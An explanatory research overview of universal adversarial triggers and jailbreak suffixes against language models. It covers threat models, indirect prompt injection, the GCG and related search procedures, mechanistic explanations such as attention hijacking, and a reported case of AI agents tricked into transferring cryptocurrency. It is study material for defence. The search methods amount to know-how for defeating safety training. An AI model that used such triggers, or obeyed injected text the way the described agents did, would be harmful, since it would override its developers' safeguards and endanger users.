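# Why attack a language model with one string for every input? Threat models and motives for universal adversarial triggers

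## What is a universal attack on a language model, and who takes part in it?

A universal adversarial trigger is a fixed piece of text that pushes a language model towards a result an attacker has chosen, whatever other text surrounds it. A language model is a program that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes how probable each possible next token is. Chatbots, translation systems and coding assistants run on such models. In most attacks on them, the attacker alters one question or document until the model makes a mistake. An attacker who finds a universal trigger can reuse the same string on many inputs.

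Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. One of their targets was a small model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. They put the same three words, "zoning tapping fiennes", in front of every positive review in a test set, and the model's accuracy on those reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1%. They had excluded openly emotional words from the search for triggers, so these three words contain no opinion of any film.

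The reason for wanting such a string is less obvious when the model writes text, because a person who wants an insulting paragraph can type one. Whether a trigger helps an attacker depends on who the attacker is, whose model it is and what each of them can see. Security researchers call a description of these facts a threat model.

### From images to text

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial input broadly, as anything an attacker deliberately designs to make a machine-learning model err. The input can look ordinary, and it need not be an altered copy of another input. For a model that writes free text, "err" needs a slightly broader meaning, because an open question rarely has one correct answer. An attack on such a model succeeds when the model produces output that the attacker wanted and the developer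 or the user did not, such as racist abuse or instructions that the developer had trained the model to withhold.

The universal version began with photographs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, a paper that appeared at a computer vision conference in 2017, started from the known fact that tiny changes to an image's pixels can make a classifier mislabel it. Until then an attacker had to compute those changes afresh for each image, with full knowledge of the model. The team looked for a single pattern $v$ that would do for nearly all images, under two conditions:

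$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat k(x+v)\neq \hat k(x)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

Here $x$ is an image from the distribution $\mu$ of natural images, and $\hat k(x)$ is the label the classifier gives it. The first condition caps the size of the pattern at $\xi$, so that people hardly notice it. The second requires the pattern to change the label of at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of images. Across six networks, patterns under one such cap changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 validation images that were not used to compute them. For one of the networks, a pattern computed from only 500 images changed the labels of more than 30% of the validation images.

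*A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) reports that universal attacks had spread to audio, video and text by 2021. A word can't be changed by an invisibly small amount, so Wallace and colleagues add whole tokens to the front or the end of the input, where a human reader can see them. Their triggers are also meant to have a more specific effect than the original image patterns, which is to change the prediction to a label the attacker picked beforehand. Zhang and colleagues count only these changes in the targeted fooling ratio, and count every changed prediction in the fooling ratio.

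### One input or every input

The difference between an ordinary attack and a universal one shows most clearly in what each tries to minimise. Take one input $x$, say a particular film review. The per-input attack looks for

$$t^*(x)=\arg\min_t\ L\big(\tilde y,\ f(t;x)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, and $f(t;x)$ is its output when the added tokens $t$ are placed next to $x$. The attacker wants the output $\tilde y$, for instance the label "negative". The loss $L$ falls as the model gives $\tilde y$ a higher probability, and $\arg\min_t$ means "the $t$ that makes $L$ smallest". The answer $t^*(x)$ depends on $x$, so the attacker needs a new search for each review.

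A universal attack replaces the single input with an average:

$$t^*=\arg\min_t\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[L\big(\tilde y,\ f(t;x)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the distribution of inputs the attacker expects, such as all positive film reviews, and $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}$ is the mean over inputs drawn from it. The resulting string $t^*$ no longer depends on any one $x$. An attacker cannot average over every possible review, so in practice they average over a sample and test whether the string also works on inputs outside it.

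Under this formula, one string has to serve every input, so its average loss can never be lower than that of strings tailored to each input. The attacker gives up some strength in exchange for a string that can be reused. Wallace and colleagues note that nobody needs access to the target model at the moment of attack, and that anyone can use a string once it circulates. The formula also makes "universal" a statistical claim, because a low average loss leaves room for inputs on which the trigger fails. Studies therefore report an attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the attack produces the result the attacker wants.

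When a model writes text, an attacker needs a broader target than one exact sentence. A good model continues the user's own words grammatically, so no trigger will produce the same sentence after every possible input. When Wallace and colleagues attacked GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, they therefore sought output similar in content to a collection of racist statements. Thirty handwritten statements were enough to find a six-token trigger, and 63 of the 100 samples GPT-2 generated with it contained an explicitly racist statement.

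Later work applied the same objective to chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) places the trigger after the user's request, as an adversarial suffix, and seeks one suffix that makes the model comply with any request. Here $\tilde y$ varies with $x$, since the target output is the opening of a reply that agrees to that particular request. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, used this set-up with 20-token suffixes, averaging over 25 harmful instructions. The loss covers only the opening words of agreement, and the attacker relies on the model to continue from there. Finding a good $t$ among all possible token sequences is a hard search problem with its own methods.

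### Three claims in one word

The title of that 2024 paper looks like a contradiction because "universal" can mean success across inputs, across models or across target outputs. The averaged objective measures only success across inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls an attack universal if it affects a model on a range of separate queries, and transferable if it also affects models other than the one on which the attacker found it.

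Image researchers used "universal" from the start both for attacks that work across inputs and for attacks that work across models. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their patterns "doubly universal" because a pattern computed on one network also changed more than half the labels on each of the five others. Meade and colleagues then tested both properties on chatbots and found that a trigger can work across many inputs on one model but fail on another. Triggers did not transfer consistently among 13 openly available models. Yet on several of those models, a trigger that worked on the instructions used to build it also worked on new harmful instructions from other subject areas.

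Success across target outputs gets less attention, but it matters a good deal to an attacker whose aims change. Wallace and colleagues found an example in reading comprehension, where a model answers a question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. Their trigger for "why" questions combined a violent phrase that they wanted the model to give as its answer, which later work on injected text would call the payload, with surrounding tokens that led the model to select it. The model gave that phrase as its answer to 31.6% of "why" questions. When they changed the payload but kept the surrounding tokens, without running a new search, the rate rose to 44.5%. With new payloads in the triggers for "who", "when" and "where" questions, the success rates were between 40.8% and 49.2%. The result shows that the same surrounding tokens can work with different payloads. However, these were small models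 from 2019 that were markedly prone to selecting phrases that seemed to fit the question type, so the result is little evidence of how common such reusable tokens are for larger models.

Chatbot researchers also use "universal" more loosely. A universal jailbreak is a prompting strategy that gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of harmful queries in some domain, and it need not involve a fixed string. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on models that also take images or sound, lists as universal jailbreaks both optimised "master keys" and a method by Jeong and colleagues that transforms each harmful input into an unfamiliar form. An attacker using that method repeats the procedure but sends different text every time, so a filter that searches for a known string would miss the attack, although it would stop a leaked trigger.

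### The parts of a threat model

Gilmer and colleagues drew up their taxonomy because, they argued, most papers on defences studied abstract games with no particular attacker in mind. They ask what the attacker wants and knows, what inputs the attacker may submit, and who moves first.

An attack on a classifier can be targeted, meaning it must cause one specific error, or untargeted, meaning any error will do. For systems that generate text, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the damage the attacker intends: making the system unavailable, manipulating its output to serve the attacker's purpose, extracting private information, or enabling misuse that the owner has tried to block.

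The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's internals, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the answers, perhaps only a limited number of times. The formulas above require white-box access during the search, because Wallace and colleagues use the model's parameters to compute how the loss responds to each token. They don't require any particular access later, when somebody uses the string.

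A universal trigger also differs from a backdoor in the access the attacker needs. A backdoor is a hidden response to a chosen signal, which an attacker plants by tampering with a model's training data, code or parameters. An attacker can find a universal trigger without any such tampering, in a finished model that someone else trained in good faith.

On permitted inputs the taxonomy has five grades, and Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real case of each.

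| Limit on the attacker | What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes no person can detect | They found no convincing case |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing broadcast, cropped to evade a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would look genuine to an onlooker | An innocent-sounding advertisement that gives orders to a home voice assistant |
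| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam, which must still deliver its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief trying to get past face recognition on a stolen phone |

A chatbot user with a forbidden request is most like the spammer. The request has to stay intact, but the rest of the prompt can be gibberish because no other person is there to notice, though an automatic filter may be. An attacker who hides a trigger on a public web page may also need text that doesn't make human visitors suspicious. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of the problem, which calls for "sensible" triggers that read like natural language.

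The same taxonomy distinguishes attackers who choose the input they alter from those who have to take whatever input arrives. An attacker who chooses the input can tailor the attack to it, so universality is a convenience. An attacker who must act before seeing the input has little choice but to look for a string that works well on average across the possible inputs.

Gilmer and colleagues say that the side that moves second has a large advantage because it can respond to the other's finished work. A trigger search starts after the developer has fixed the model, which favours the attacker. Once the string is public, the attacker has committed to it and the developer can respond.

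### The user and the outsider

An attacker can reach a language model from two positions. The first is as the system's primary user, and Vassilev and colleagues call attacks from this position direct prompting attacks. The attacker writes the request, sees the whole reply and can try again if it isn't what they wanted. Users of a commercial chatbot normally cannot see the model's parameters or the system prompt, the standing instructions that the application's developer places before the conversation. The attacker may want to get past a refusal, extract the system prompt, or misdirect tools that the model can operate. The harm falls on the application's owner or on people hurt by what the attacker does with the answer.

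The other kind of attacker is an outsider who never uses the application. Many systems fetch web pages, documents or emails and pass them to the model along with the user's question. Instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so text in a fetched page can act as an instruction. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, and the attacker only needs to control something the system will fetch. The victim is often the user, who gets a false answer or loses private data.

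An outsider has to plant the text before the user types anything, so they usually don't know the question, the system prompt or the other documents that will appear beside it, and they may never see the reply. The question, system prompt and other documents make up $x$ in the formula. Because this attacker doesn't know $x$, they need a text that works well on average over $D$. The user at the keyboard knows exactly what $x$ is, so for them a text that works across $D$ mainly saves the work of writing a new one for each input.

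Some outsiders know more about the input than others, and Wallace and colleagues considered both kinds in 2019. In one of their scenarios, an attacker alters a web page so that a search engine or home assistant gives vulgar answers. This attacker can guess the type of question but not its wording. In another, someone adds a sentence to a fake news article so that a detector classifies it as legitimate. This attacker wrote the article, so they know the whole input and could build an attack for that text alone.

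Their GPT-2 experiment is harder to fit to a threat model. The trigger came before words typed by an innocent user, and the model produced a racist continuation. Outside a laboratory, an attacker would need a way to insert text before another person's words, and would have to prefer doing so to publishing the abuse directly.

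## How are universal triggers found, and why can one string work on many inputs?

Attackers can't test every possible trigger. Wallace and colleagues used a six-token trigger against GPT-2, whose vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{28}$ sequences of that length. Attackers instead start with a string that has no effect and improve it step by step. If they have the model's weights, they can calculate which replacements look promising, and most published searches rely on this calculation.

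### Replacing one token at a time

A language model first looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector. For a given input, the attacker can compute the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if the embedding at one position of the trigger moved slightly in any direction. An attacker working on an image can follow the gradient directly, since a pixel can take almost any value. In text, each position has to hold the embedding of a real token, so the attacker needs to know how the loss changes when one token is replaced with another.

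Wallace and colleagues adapted an earlier attack, HotFlip, which estimates the effect of such a jump from the gradient alone. Let $e$ be the present embedding, $e'$ the embedding of a possible replacement, and $\bar g$ the gradient averaged over a batch of inputs. The estimated change in the average loss is

$$(e'-e)\cdot\bar g$$

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. A negative number predicts that the replacement will make the attacker's chosen output more likely. The search runs like this:

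1. The attacker fixes the trigger's length and fills it with a neutral word, for instance "the the the".
2. They attach this trigger to a batch of inputs, run the model, and average the gradient at each trigger position over the batch.
3. For each position, they score every token in the vocabulary with the formula and keep the best few, between 20 and 100 in the 2019 experiments.
4. Working from left to right, they put these candidates into the trigger, run the model again and keep whichever versions give the lowest actual loss on the batch.
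5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until the trigger stops improving.

A toy example shows the effect of the averaging. Suppose embeddings have only two entries, the current token has embedding $(1,0)$, and the batch contains two inputs. The attacker can replace the token with A, at $(0,0)$, or B, at $(1,-2)$. Choosing A changes the embedding by $(-1,0)$, and choosing B changes it by $(0,-2)$.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Average |
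|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0.4, −0.2) | (0.2, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.2) |
| Score of A | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Score of B | +0.4 | −1.2 | −0.4 |

B should weaken the attack on input 1, so an attacker who cares only about that input picks A. For a universal trigger, the attacker picks B because its large gain on input 2 outweighs the loss on input 1.

The score assumes that the loss changes in a straight line from the old embedding to the new one. B lies twice as far away as A, so its score is less reliable, and step 4 is meant to catch such errors. Wallace and colleagues report that scoring the whole vocabulary took less compute than a single run of any model they attacked.

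Step 4 can keep several versions of the trigger at each stage, a technique called beam search. Keeping five helped a lot with reading comprehension but hardly at all with classifiers. Longer triggers did more damage. One added word reduced accuracy on positive film reviews to 46%, and ten reduced it to 13%. Restarting the search from different random strings led to similar losses, so a model can have many effective triggers.

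For the GPT-2 attack, Wallace and colleagues first averaged over samples of user text, then left user text out of the search and got similar results. The search only raised the probability of racist statements directly after the trigger, yet the trigger still worked when a user's words came in between. Averaging over inputs is evidently not the only way to find a string that works on many of them.

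### A search aimed at refusals

Chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests were harder to attack automatically, and some researchers reported that their searches found no reliable attacks. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Andy Zou and colleagues attacked these chatbots reliably with a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG keeps the main idea of the 2019 search but changes the target and how it chooses replacements.

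The target is the opening of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. A complete harmful answer would be a poor target because many different answers would serve the attacker, and each fits only one request. The word "Sure" alone would also be a poor target, because a suffix like "Forget that and tell me a joke" would make "Sure" more likely without helping the attacker.

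To make the suffix universal, Zou and colleagues add up the loss over $J$ requests, and to make it work on several models they add it up over $M$ models as well:

$$\min_s\ \sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{J}-\log p_m\big(y_j \mid x_j,\, s\big)$$

Here $s$ is the suffix, $x_j$ is one of the requests, $y_j$ is the compliant opening for that request, and $p_m$ is the probability that model $m$ gives that opening. The search limits the length of each gradient to one before adding them, which stops any single request from outweighing the others. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than using every request from the start.

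At each step, GCG finds the 256 most promising tokens for each of the suffix's 20 positions. It draws 512 single-token changes at random from this pool, runs the model on each, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, picks one position beforehand and tries replacements only there. With the same number of candidates per step, each method built one suffix from 25 harmful requests, and Zou and colleagues tested it on 100 new ones. Searching all positions helped a lot on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where GCG's suffix succeeded on 84% of the new requests and AutoPrompt's on 35%. On Vicuna-7B, which was easier to attack, both reached 98%.

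This takes far more computation than the 2019 search. A 500-step search tests 256,000 candidates. Once all 25 requests are in use, each candidate needs 25 runs of the model, so the total can approach 6.4 million runs for a single model.

On Llama-2, suffixes that GCG built separately for individual requests succeeded on 56% of them, while the shared suffix succeeded on 84% of requests not used to build it. This is surprising because, with a perfect search, tailored suffixes would do at least as well as a shared one. The two tests used different sets of requests, which may explain part of the gap. The rest suggests that real searches stop far short of the best string, and that working on several requests at once sometimes keeps them from getting stuck.

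Reported success rates also depend on how success is defined. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) took its scoring rule from Zou and colleagues and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Under this rule, a rambling or useless answer can count as a success. Optimizing a suffix on several models together doesn't guarantee that it will work on others, and a suffix optimized on a single model is even less likely to transfer. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), suffixes built on Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

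### Cheaper, more fluent and less informed searches

Most of GCG's cost comes from running the model on hundreds of candidates at every step. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, avoid this by working with blends of tokens. Each position in the suffix holds a set of weights, one for every token in the vocabulary, which are never negative and sum to one. An update called exponentiated gradient descent changes the weights at all positions at once:

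$$w_i\ \leftarrow\ \frac{w_i\,e^{-\eta g_i}}{\sum_k w_k\,e^{-\eta g_k}}$$

The weight $w_i$ of token $i$ shrinks if its gradient $g_i$ is positive and grows if it is negative, and $\eta$ sets the step size. For example, if two tokens each have a weight of 0.5, their gradients are 5 and −5, and $\eta=0.1$, one update changes the weights to about 0.27 and 0.73. Dividing by the sum keeps the total at one, so the method needs no separate correction.

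A chatbot accepts only text, not blends of tokens, so after each update the method takes the token with the largest weight at every position and computes the loss of the resulting string. It returns the string with the lowest loss found during the search. Additional terms in the loss push the weights at each position towards a single token, so the conversion to text changes little. The search settled within a few hundred steps on one graphics card and took much less time per request than GCG. The method needs full access to the model's weights, and its proof of convergence doesn't cover the variant used in the experiments.

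Biswas and colleagues then built one suffix for 50 harmful requests in each of four collections. Success ranged from 12.5% on Llama-2 to 52% on Mistral, but they appear to have measured it on the same 50 requests that they used in the search. These figures show how well one string can fit requests the attacker already has, but are little evidence of how well it would work on new ones. The shared suffixes did worse than individual ones on four of the five models and better only on Vicuna. On Falcon, for example, success was 50.5% with individual suffixes and 25.5% with shared ones. So the advantage of the shared suffix in the GCG experiment on Llama-2 does not hold generally.

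These rates look low partly because an answer counted as a success only if two automatic judges both rated it harmful. In the same comparison, GCG succeeded on only 13.5% of individual requests to Llama-2, against 56% in the original experiment. The two experiments also used different requests, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the judges. Success rates from different papers are therefore not comparable.

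Other researchers have tried to make triggers read like ordinary English, since strings of unrelated words are easy to notice and filter. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) use a text generator that turns a vector of random numbers into a phrase. They adjust the vector using the gradient of the classifier's loss, and keep it near its starting point so that the phrases stay readable. After 1,000 steps from each of 256 starting points, they pick a trigger by its effect on the classifier and its probability under GPT-2.

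These triggers were moderately weaker than those from the 2019 method. An eight-word trigger cut a classifier's accuracy on negative reviews from 82.57% to 8.55%, while the 2019 method cut it to 2.85%. Raters who compared both kinds of trigger side by side found the new one more natural in 78% of judgements. However, they accepted only 44% of the texts containing the new triggers as natural, compared with 83% of genuine texts.

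*Universal Adversarial Triggers* uses a simpler method to produce fluent triggers. It runs the 2019 search but keeps only candidates that fit common patterns of word types, such as adverb, adjective, noun, and it penalises phrases to which GPT-2 assigns low probability. One result was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". Putting these words before a favourable review lowers the classifier's accuracy, but a human reader might also call the combined text negative. Wallace and colleagues and Song and colleagues both excluded opinion words for this reason. In the 2026 experiments, even a trigger picked from randomly sampled words, "pointless sooooo lifeless", reduced accuracy from 91% to 11%. Because such words may make the text itself negative, these low scores don't show that the classifier made many errors.

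An attacker may also lack examples of the inputs. *MINIMAL* (2021) starts with model inversion, which uses the model's parameters to construct artificial inputs that the model assigns strongly to one class. The trigger search then runs on these inputs, so the attacker needs the parameters but no real data. According to *Finding the Cheat Code*, a summary by one of the method's developers, a five-token trigger lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%.

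*FlipJev* (2026) attacks models that choose from a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no, using only queries and without access to their parameters. The attack scores each candidate suffix by the average probability of "no" over ten documents. Across nine datasets, the suffixes it found flipped the decision on 114 of 264 new documents (43%), while a neutral note flipped none. None of the suffixes is a command. Most are fragments of a question about whether the negative answer is accurate. Altered versions of the suffixes flipped at most 4% of documents, so the exact words and their order matter. The method works only where the attacker can read the model's probabilities, which many chatbot services don't show. A yes-or-no decision is also a much easier target than a long harmful answer.

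| Method | What the attacker must have | Main cost of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | Weights; sample inputs or target texts | One score per vocabulary token, then model runs on the best 20 to 100 |
| GCG | Weights of one or more models; harmful requests | 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, each run on every request in use |
| Biswas and colleagues | Weights; harmful requests | A few hundred updates, with gradients for every request |
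| Song and colleagues | Weights; sample inputs; a trained text generator | 1,000 updates from each of 256 starts |
| *MINIMAL* | Weights | Making artificial inputs, then a trigger search |
| *FlipJev* | Answers with probabilities; ten documents | Ten queries per candidate |

### Words that give away the label

It is surprising that one string can work on many inputs, but for some classifiers the training data explains it. SNLI is a widely used collection of sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). People wrote the second sentences to fit a given label and fell into habits, so certain words appear mostly under one label. A model can use these words to predict the label while making little use of the first sentence.

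Wallace and colleagues measured the habits with pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

The value is high when word $w$ appears with label $c$ more often than chance would predict. When all words in SNLI's second sentences were ranked by this value for each label, the ten trigger words the search had found for "contradiction" were all above the 97th percentile, and "nobody" ranked highest. That word alone made one model label 99.43% of entailment pairs as contradictions.

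They then reversed the test. Without any gradient search, they took words with very high scores for contradiction and placed them in front of second sentences that followed from the first. The model's accuracy on these pairs fell from about 89% to 2.26% with "no" and 1.45% with "tv". An attacker could have found these triggers by counting words. *MINIMAL* similarly argues that one can mine either the model or the dataset for the same triggers.

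The artefact explanation also accounts for why triggers rarely made models label a contradiction or a neutral pair as entailment. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models associate entailment with words shared by the two sentences. A fixed trigger can't raise this overlap in every pair, because the words differ from pair to pair.

Word statistics explain much less of why triggers work in reading comprehension. Wallace and colleagues identified words that tend to appear within four tokens of a correct answer and built 20 triggers for each question type from the highest-scoring words. For "why" questions, the best of these triggers never worked on the model they had attacked, while the trigger from the gradient search succeeded 31.6% of the time. For "where" questions, the best word-statistics trigger succeeded 19.9% of the time and the gradient-search trigger 42.9%.

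Another experiment suggests that the models also use a cruder shortcut, choosing a phrase of the type the question word calls for. The researchers cut every question down to its question word, leaving only "who?" or "when?", and the triggers succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where" and 96% of the time for "why". The trigger contained a phrase that seemed to fit. In both cases, a single string works on many inputs because the model uses the same shortcut on all of them. However, the evidence comes from small models trained for one task and doesn't directly explain why a chatbot stops refusing.

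### A trigger as a point in the model's space

GPT-2's triggers look like nonsense, so counting words is unlikely to explain why they work. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (Subhash, Bialas and colleagues, 2023) suggests that, inside the model, a trigger may act like a vector in the region that represents the kind of text the attacker wants. If the attacker wants racist text, the model would then continue much as if it had read a meaningful racist sentence.

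To test this, they compared the racist trigger for the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) with several groups of sentences, including the target statements from the search, other racist statements, harmless sentences about the same racial groups, and sentences about climate change. They averaged the model's final-layer vectors over the tokens of each sentence, then applied UMAP, a method designed to reduce the number of dimensions while keeping nearby points close together. The trigger was closest to the racist statements with anywhere from 3 to 250 dimensions and under four distance measures.

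Triggers on two other topics, vaccination and a flat Earth, lay near the statements the attacker wanted but also near opposing ones, and GPT-2 sometimes wrote in favour of vaccines. Nearness seems to indicate a shared topic more reliably than a shared opinion.

Each trigger contains words from its topic, so it may lie close to sentences on that topic simply because they share vocabulary. Shared vocabulary can't fully explain the attack's success, since the one meaningful word in the racist trigger did not have the same effect on its own. But Subhash and colleagues didn't move the vectors and check how the output changed, so their evidence doesn't show that a trigger's position causes the output. They also warn that UMAP can give an incomplete picture, and they studied only three triggers on one small model.

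Later research found a "refusal direction" in many chatbots, along which the internal state moves when the model is about to refuse. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that how far a suffix pushes the state away from this direction correlated most strongly with whether the suffix carried over. For some models, how strongly the request itself pointed towards refusal also mattered. These results suggest a simple explanation for universality, in which a suffix gives every request roughly the same push away from refusal and succeeds on those that didn't point too strongly towards refusal to begin with.

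### Attention at the end of the prompt

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) traces how such a push might reach the model's answer. A chat application wraps the user's message in fixed tokens, and the last few mark where the reply begins. These tokens come after the request and the suffix, so the model has to gather the information it will use to start its answer at their positions. It does so through attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

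The team used GCG to build 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, optimising each for a single harmful request. They then tested the suffixes on 741 requests and graded the answers with a classifier trained to recognise harmful replies. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. As with the GPT-2 trigger, some universality appeared even though it was not an optimisation goal.

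Two interventions show that the suffix's influence on the last prompt tokens is important to the attack. Blocking attention from the suffix to those tokens made almost all of 1,000 previously successful attacks fail. Copying the attention output at the same tokens from successful prompts into failed ones was enough to make most of the failed attacks succeed.

To compare suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculate what share of the attention output at the final prompt token comes from each part of the prompt. If $Y$ is the total output in one layer and $Y_i$ the part contributed by token $i$, the dominance of a group of tokens $T$ is

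$$D_T=\frac{\big\langle \sum_{i\in T}Y_i,\ Y\big\rangle}{\|Y\|^2}$$

The angle brackets denote a dot product, as the dot does in the 2019 search. The dominance values of all tokens sum to one, so a suffix with a large share leaves little for the request. GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of other suffixes, including handwritten instructions to comply.

More universal suffixes also tended to be more dominant. In layer 20, where the link was strong, the rank correlation over 350 suffixes was 0.55, which leaves much of the variation unexplained. The link also held among attacks that the model refused, so successful attacks alone don't explain it.

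A correlation can't establish whether dominance makes a suffix universal, so the team added a term to GCG's objective that rewards attention from the suffix to the last prompt tokens. The search still used one request at a time and took no more computation than before. The table gives the average share of test requests on which the resulting suffixes worked.

| Model | Plain GCG | GCG with the attention term | Gain |
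|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 11.18% | 20.88% | 1.9 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.10% | 9.45% | 4.5 times |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.08% | 38.60% | 1.1 times |

The largest gain the paper claims, five times, was on Llama, where the starting success rate was very low and the improved suffixes still failed on nine requests out of ten. The gain was small on Qwen, where plain GCG already did well. Weakening the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the last prompt tokens had a clearer effect, cutting success on a set of GCG attacks from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most one percentage point.

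This explanation is the best tested because it rests on interventions as well as correlations, but the evidence covers only GCG suffixes on three fairly small chatbots. It may not extend to classifiers. Subhash and colleagues also expected triggers to draw unusual attention, but found no conclusive sign of it in DistilBERT, a small model they attacked on film reviews. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much a suffix contributes through attention, but did not establish what information it carries or what other parts of the network do with it.

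*AnchorRep* (2026) attributes universal suffixes to safety training that is too weak. In its experiments with GCG, suffixes that reached only a mediocre loss on the request they were optimised for worked better on other requests than suffixes with a low loss. A suffix built in ten steps on Mistral-7B, which took seconds, succeeded on 30% of attempts with new requests. *AnchorRep* suggests that long optimisation fits a suffix to the wording of one request, while a short search finds a broad weakness shared by many requests. The ten-step test used only eight new requests and a model that is comparatively easy to attack, so it doesn't rule out universal suffixes on better-trained models, but it does show that an attacker may need very little search on a weak one.

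## Why not simply write the harmful content oneself?

Anyone can write a racist paragraph, so the 2019 attack on GPT-2 looks like wasted effort. Wallace and colleagues wrote thirty racist statements to give their search for a trigger a target. They then judged 98 of 100 samples of the model's output to be about race or offensive, including 63 that were explicitly racist. An attacker in their place would already have the kind of text the trigger is meant to produce, and could post the thirty statements, all of them racist, without model weights or a search.

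Anyone could use GPT-2 to produce abuse in bulk without a trigger, because OpenAI had released the model publicly and had not trained it to refuse requests. Pamela Mishkin, whose study of universal perturbations was a final project in OpenAI's Scholars programme (OpenAI, 2020), raised the objection early on. In her blog post *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (not the 2026 paper of the same title on fluent triggers), she called the threat model "a bit unclear" and pointed out that there are easier ways to generate and distribute hate speech. She added that someone who fills a long prompt with racist language will probably get racist language back.

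The trigger did expose a real weakness in GPT-2, and the effect did not come solely from the token that names a group of people. When Wallace and colleagues tried that word by itself, only 2% of 100 samples contained explicit racism. GPT-2 still produced egregious text when they kept the other tokens and named a different group. The full trigger also worked on a version of GPT-2 about three times as large, which wrote more fluently and was explicitly racist 58% of the time. These results matter to anyone who studies the model, but they give an attacker no reason to use the trigger instead of writing the harmful text directly.

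An attacker who only wants the text to exist can write it themselves. Other attackers care which system produces it, or what that system does as a result.

### What writing cannot supply

Some attackers want a particular decision from a model rather than text. A spammer can type "this is not spam", but the message reaches nobody unless the filter classifies it that way. Wallace and colleagues mention spam filters and fake-news detectors as possible targets. In their experiments on film reviews, adding "comedy comedy blutarsky" to the start of negative reviews lowered a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.6% to 23.6%. Someone who only wanted a positive label could write a positive review, so the trigger helps only if the negative text has to stay, as the advertisement has to stay in spam.

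A spammer knows the whole message and can search for a trigger that works on it, so a universal trigger only saves repeated searches. This matters more if the message changes often.

A system's output can also be attributed to someone else. Wallace and colleagues give translation systems and predictive keyboards as examples, and note that a translation error once led to a person's arrest. Facebook's software had accidentally translated "good morning" as "attack them". A stranger who posted "attack them" under his own name probably wouldn't have got anyone else arrested. To cause such an error on purpose, an attacker would have to place a trigger beside words that another person hasn't typed yet. The attacker can't know those words, and so in this case needs a string that works on almost anything. The GPT-2 experiment, which puts its trigger in front of an innocent user's words, makes most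 sense as a model of this situation.

An attacker may also want access to money, private data or tools, which they can't get by writing harmful content themselves. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an attacker tricked two AI agents on the social network X, xAI's chatbot Grok and a trading bot called Bankrbot, into transferring cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* is more cautious, and says the user reportedly sent a membership token to Grok's wallet, then asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code and pass it on. The attacker wanted Grok's authority over a wallet, which they couldn't have gained by writing under their own name. But they wrote the message for a single target, so a universal trigger would have added nothing.

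An attacker may also lack the knowledge to write the content. Writing abuse takes no expertise, but few people could write working instructions for a dangerous technical procedure, so a chatbot user may hope to get them from a model. This user knows the exact request, so an attack built for that request would be enough.

### Two reasons to reuse a string

In most of these cases, the attacker needs an attack, but it doesn't have to be universal. Wallace and colleagues wanted universality because nobody needs access to the target model at the moment of attack and because unskilled people can reuse the string.

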